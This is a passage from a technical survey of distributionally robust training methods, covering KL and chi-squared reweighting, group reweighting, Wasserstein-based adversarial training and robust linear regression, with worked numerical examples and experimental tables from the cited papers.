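The other result also covers limited models and finite data, provided the output is a single number. Any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one whose gradient grows faster on examples with large losses. With KL, the steeper loss is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. For the logistic loss with $\lambda=1$, this gives a constant plus the exponential loss, another standard classification loss that is more sensitive to outliers. Robust training can still produce a different classifier when the model is limited, but there is no general reason for that classifier to make fewer mistakes after the data shifts.

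### Squared loss

In regression, models are usually tested with the same loss function they were trained on, and it takes more than two values. Ranking models by worst-case loss can then give a different order from ranking them by average loss. Suppose model A misses every one of ten targets by 1, while model B predicts nine exactly and misses the tenth by 3. Model B has the lower mean squared error, 0.9 against 1. An adversary with a KL budget of 0.1 can't raise model A's error, because model A's losses are all equal, but it can raise the weight of model B's one mistake from 10% to 26%. Model B's worst-case error is therefore 2.3, so model A ranks first.

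Giving the tenth example more weight is useful if it represents a group that may become more common. If it is a recording error, the adversary forces the model to fit the error. A budget of 0.5 gives that example half the weight, and a budget of 1 gives it 69%. Hu and colleagues warn that regression data need a careful check for outliers before using this method.

The worst-case error also depends on the tails of the error distribution. If every model's errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the worst shift within a KL budget of 0.1 multiplies each model's mean squared error by 1.77, so their ranking stays the same. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ is infinite for every $\lambda$. The true worst-case error is then infinite for any positive budget, even though an estimate from a finite sample is finite.

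Chi-squared is less extreme. For small budgets $\rho$, its worst-case loss is the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the losses. This formula gives 1.75 for model B and needs no search over $\lambda$.

### Reweighting groups

The ranking result depends on the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. Hu and colleagues required the adversary to give every example in a group the same weight. The user chooses the groups, such as classes or the places where the data were collected.

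The ranking of classifiers can now change too. Suppose the data has two groups of equal size. One classifier has an error of 0.10 on both groups. Another has an error of 0.02 on one group and 0.16 on the other, so its average error is lower, at 0.09. With a KL budget of 0.1, the adversary can raise one group's share from 50% to 72%. The second classifier's worst-case error is then 0.12, while the first one's stays at 0.10.

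The experiments used linear classifiers and a KL budget of 0.5. The table gives the percentage error averaged over 50 random splits of the data, with the classes as the groups. Each cell shows the ordinary error followed by the worst-case error over groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighted examples | Reweighted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
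| Letter | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
| MNIST | 10.0 / 14.4 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 13.8 |

In all twelve comparisons, reweighting individual examples gave a higher ordinary error than ordinary training, probably because of the outliers. Reweighting groups gave the lowest worst-case error in all but one, but usually raised ordinary error somewhat. The test used the same groups and budget as the training, so these results provide little evidence about shifts the user did not anticipate.

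### Moving inputs with a Wasserstein budget

A Wasserstein budget lets the adversary change the inputs themselves. Its dual, given in the first section, contains a separate search for each input, to find the change that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. For a neural network, finding the exact maximum can be NP-hard.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the search manageable by choosing $\lambda$ in advance instead of $\rho$:

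$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_P\Big[\max_{x'}\;L(f_\theta(x'),y)-\lambda\,c(x,x')\Big].$$

Let $c$ be half the squared distance. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most $\kappa$ in any direction, then for $\lambda>\kappa$ the penalty curves downwards faster than the loss curves upwards, so the expression has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

The regression example from the first section, with weights $(3,4)$, a prediction of 7 and a target of 6, shows where the limit lies. A perturbation of length $t$ in the worst direction gives a squared error of $(1+5t)^2$, which has a curvature of 50. The adversary maximizes

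$$(1+5t)^2-\frac{\lambda}{2}t^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{10}{\lambda-50}.$$

At $\lambda=150$, the perturbation has length 0.1 and the squared error is 2.25, as in the first section. At $\lambda=60$ the length is 1, and at $\lambda=50$ or below the maximum is infinite.

The length of each perturbation is also proportional to the original error. An example that the model misses by 2 moves twice as far as one it misses by 1, and an example it predicts exactly does not move. With a fixed limit on each perturbation, all three would move equally far.

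#### The algorithm and its certificate

The training loop resembles that of Mądry and colleagues. It takes 15 gradient steps on the penalized loss before each weight update. This makes it 5 to 10 times slower than ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

In return, Sinha and colleagues obtain a certificate. With high probability, for every budget $\rho$, the worst-case expected loss is at most

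$$\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\max_{x'}\big\{L(f_\theta(x'),y_i)-\lambda\,c(x_i,x')\big\}+\text{an error term that shrinks as }1/\sqrt n.$$

The certificate applies to the average loss, not to any single input. Its error term can be too large for security-critical uses, and Sinha and colleagues left it out of their plots. The proof assumes a bounded loss, so it covers squared error only if the outputs are bounded. The single-peak condition needs a smooth network, which excludes ReLU, the most common activation function, because it has a kink at zero.

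On MNIST, the condition held for 98% of the training images. Every method that Sinha and colleagues tested classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Their own method made the fewest mistakes under small attacks but did worse than other forms of adversarial training under large ones. Large attacks correspond to a small $\lambda$, where the certificate's assumptions fail and the method becomes a heuristic like the others.

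#### Distance between features

Two photographs of the same street, one taken by day and one by night, differ in almost every pixel. A budget that allows this change in pixel space also allows changes that destroy the image. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, therefore measured the transport cost between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. (Maximum-entropy augmentation adds its entropy term to this method.)

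For large $\lambda$, the adversary's effect on the loss is approximately a penalty on the gradient with respect to the features $z$:

$$L+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\nabla_z L\|^2.$$

(The paper omits the 2, which follows from its definition of the cost.) In a softmax classifier, each class has a weight vector. This gradient is the average of those vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the correct class's vector. The penalty therefore pulls the average towards the correct class's vector, whereas weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero.

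In regression with a linear last layer $w$, the penalty carries less information. If the adversary can reach any features, the penalized squared error is exactly

$$(y-\hat y)^2\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-2\|w\|^2}.$$

Every example's loss is multiplied by the same factor, so the adversary only discourages large weights in the last layer. The factor also depends on the arbitrary scale of the features, so doubling them and halving $w$ weakens the adversary without changing any prediction.

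In digit recognition, measuring distance between features gave better results on unfamiliar kinds of images than measuring it between pixels. Volpi and colleagues also trained networks to label each pixel of simulated street scenes, using images from a single type of weather or time of day for each network. Their method usually improved accuracy in other conditions, and always did when the training images showed night scenes.

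Nobody can tune $\lambda$ on data from conditions that are still unknown. For digit classification, Volpi and colleagues trained seven models with different values of $\lambda$ and, for each image, used the most confident model's prediction. This improved accuracy further, but a regression model that outputs a single number gives no confidence score to compare.

#### A separate limit for every input

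With a budget on the average squared distance, the adversary can move a few inputs very far and leave the rest alone. The ∞-Wasserstein distance measures the largest distance that any probability mass moves, so a budget on it limits how far each input can move. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) note in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* that the problem then becomes ordinary norm-bounded adversarial training.

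### Spreading each perturbation over a ball

Wang and colleagues use an f-divergence to make norm-bounded adversarial training easier to solve. Their adversary replaces each input with a whole distribution over the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it, and pays $\eta$ times the divergence of that distribution from the uniform one. With KL, the loss for one input becomes

$$\eta\log\mathbb E_{x'\sim\text{uniform}}\big[e^{L(f_\theta(x'),y)/\eta}\big].$$

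This has the same form as the KL dual above, but it averages over possible perturbations of one input instead of over the dataset. In the regression example, suppose the perturbation can have any length up to 0.1 in either direction along the gradient. The average squared error is 1.08 and the maximum is 2.25. The formula gives 1.26 at $\eta=1$, 1.91 at $\eta=0.1$ and 2.19 at $\eta=0.01$.

The method needs no gradient with respect to the input. It draws random perturbations, weights them in proportion to $e^{L/\eta}$, and averages their gradients with respect to the model's parameters. As with Bayesian predictions, the logarithm of a sample average is biased. Like Arce and colleagues, Wang and colleagues reduce the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo. In their experiments, an update uses about four perturbations on average and at most 128, with the same bias as always using 128.

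Random sampling works poorly in high dimensions. For a 784-pixel image and a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, even the best of 128 random draws typically goes only about 9% as far along the gradient as the exact worst case. Wang and colleagues also show that when $\eta$ is large relative to $\varepsilon$, the method approximately penalizes the variance of the loss under random perturbations. When $\eta$ is small, it approaches the usual penalty on the size of the gradient, but estimating that penalty takes far more random draws.

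Even so, the method made fewer mistakes than one-step and 15-step adversarial training on three datasets of small greyscale images, especially under large attacks. The comparison did not include training on plain random noise, which would have shown how much the exponential weights contribute.

The evidence outside classification is more direct. In one simulation, a model set a price for each customer based on ten variables. Norm-bounded robust training with a one-step gradient adversary usually earned less than ordinary training. The regularized version earned more than the one-step version in every setting. In another simulation, an agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The table gives its average score over ten trials when the physics changed after training.

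| Environment | Ordinary training | Regularized robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 469 | 487 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 188 | 394 |
| Pole half as long | 356 | 443 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 271 | 418 |

### Moving and reweighting together

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, let the adversary reweight the examples and then move them, with one budget for both. Their divergence is the least total cost over all intermediate distributions $R$:

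$$D^c(Q\|P)=\min_R\big\{D(R\|P)+C(R,Q)\big\},$$

where $D$ is an f-divergence or a similar measure and $C$ is a transport cost. The dual combines the two earlier ones. With KL it is

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\;\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i^c/\lambda}\Big\},\qquad \ell_i^c=\max_{x'}\big\{L(f_\theta(x'),y_i)-\lambda\,c(x_i,x')\big\}.$$

The algorithm perturbs each image in a batch as usual, then replaces the average loss with this logarithm and learns $\lambda$ along with the network's parameters. If two perturbed images have losses of 2.25 and 0.25 and $\lambda=1$, they get 88% and 12% of the weight. The extra computation is very small, because KL adds one parameter and other f-divergences add two.

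The table shows what reweighting adds to three existing methods. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack. UDR is a form of adversarial training that replaces the hard limit on each perturbation with a soft penalty.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, reweighted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | 81.7% / 48.4% | 80.3% / 48.6% | 73.5% / 41.9% | 70.5% / 43.8% |
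| TRADES | 80.8% / 49.1% | 80.8% / 51.8% | 68.1% / 46.7% | 67.1% / 49.9% |
| MART | 81.9% / 48.2% | 81.0% / 50.6% | 68.1% / 44.8% | 65.5% / 50.2% |

Accuracy under attack rose in all six cases, and clean accuracy fell in five. The gain for TRADES on CIFAR-10 is the most convincing because clean accuracy did not change, though the table has no standard deviations. The CIFAR-100 attack was probably weak, since the networks in the InfoAT comparison scored only about 27% under AutoAttack.

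The choice of divergence seems to matter little. In a preliminary test on MNIST, Birrell and Ebrahimi measured 98.1% accuracy under attack with KL and the same with an α-divergence, which comes from another family of f-divergences. Standard adversarial training scored 97.1%.

TRADES and MART keep a hard limit on each perturbation, so an image's worst-case 0–1 loss is still 1 if some allowed perturbation causes an error and 0 otherwise. The ranking result of Hu and colleagues therefore still applies, and reweighting cannot change which classifier has the lowest error under attack. Any real improvement must come from how the steeper surrogate loss guides training.

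All these experiments used classifiers. In regression, the weights would grow exponentially with the squared error after the perturbation, so outliers would be an even greater problem than with a plain KL budget.

### Linear regression

For linear regression with squared error, a Wasserstein budget gives nearly explicit answers. For one data point and a limit $\varepsilon$ on the perturbation, the worst-case squared error is the formula of Ribeiro and colleagues from the first section:

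$$\big(|y-\beta^\top x|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

With $x=(1,1)$, $y=6$, $\beta=(3,4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case squared error is $(1+0.5)^2=2.25$. If the target were 7.2 instead, the prediction of 7 would be too low, so the adversary would lower it further to 6.5, for a squared error of $(0.2+0.5)^2=0.49$.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, extend this formula to budgets on the $p$-Wasserstein distance. The worst-case error is

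$$\max_{t\ge0}\;\frac1n\sum_i\big(|y_i-\beta^\top x_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

Each example has its own perturbation size $t_i$, and $p$ controls how unevenly the adversary can divide the budget. Add a second example that the model predicts exactly:

| Exponent | Size for the example with error 1 | Size for the example with error 0 | Worst-case mean squared error |
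|---|---|---|---|
| $p=2$ | 0.141 | 0 | 1.46 |
| $p=4$ | 0.115 | 0.070 | 1.30 |
| $p=\infty$ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.25 |

At $p=\infty$ this is adversarial training. At $p=2$ the maximum is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

If $\varepsilon$ limits each coordinate separately, minimizing this is the square-root Lasso, a standard method for finding a few relevant variables among many. The worst case is infinite for any nonzero $\beta$ when $p<2$. With $p=1$, for example, the adversary can move a share $m$ of the data by $\varepsilon/m$, which adds about $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2/m$ to the error. This grows without limit as $m$ shrinks.

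#### How large the budget should be

If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the optimal solution is $\beta=0$, which ignores the inputs. With a single data point, this happens once $\varepsilon$ reaches the length of the input, 1.41 in the example, because the adversary can then move the input to zero. When there are more variables than examples and $\varepsilon$ is positive but small enough, the model still predicts every training target exactly, using the smallest weights that do so.

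Between these extremes, Stefansson and colleagues prove that a budget proportional to $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, for $d$ input variables, makes the mean squared error shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. If only a few variables matter and the inputs are not too strongly correlated, limiting each coordinate separately improves the rate to $1/n$. The right budget does not depend on the noise level, so it can be set without estimating the noise.

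This budget is much smaller than general theory suggests. A Wasserstein ball that must contain the true distribution can shrink only as $n^{-1/d}$. Here, four times as much data halves the budget, because a linear model can be accurate even if the ball does not contain the true distribution.

The guarantees concern accuracy on the clean training inputs, not accuracy under attack. The rates are the same for every $p$ from 2 to infinity, and simulations with $p=2$, 3, 6 and $\infty$ agreed. The choice of $p$ therefore depends mainly on which attack the model should resist. A fixed limit on each input ($p=\infty$) suits an attacker who can alter every input slightly, and $p=2$ suits one who can concentrate the changes on a few inputs.
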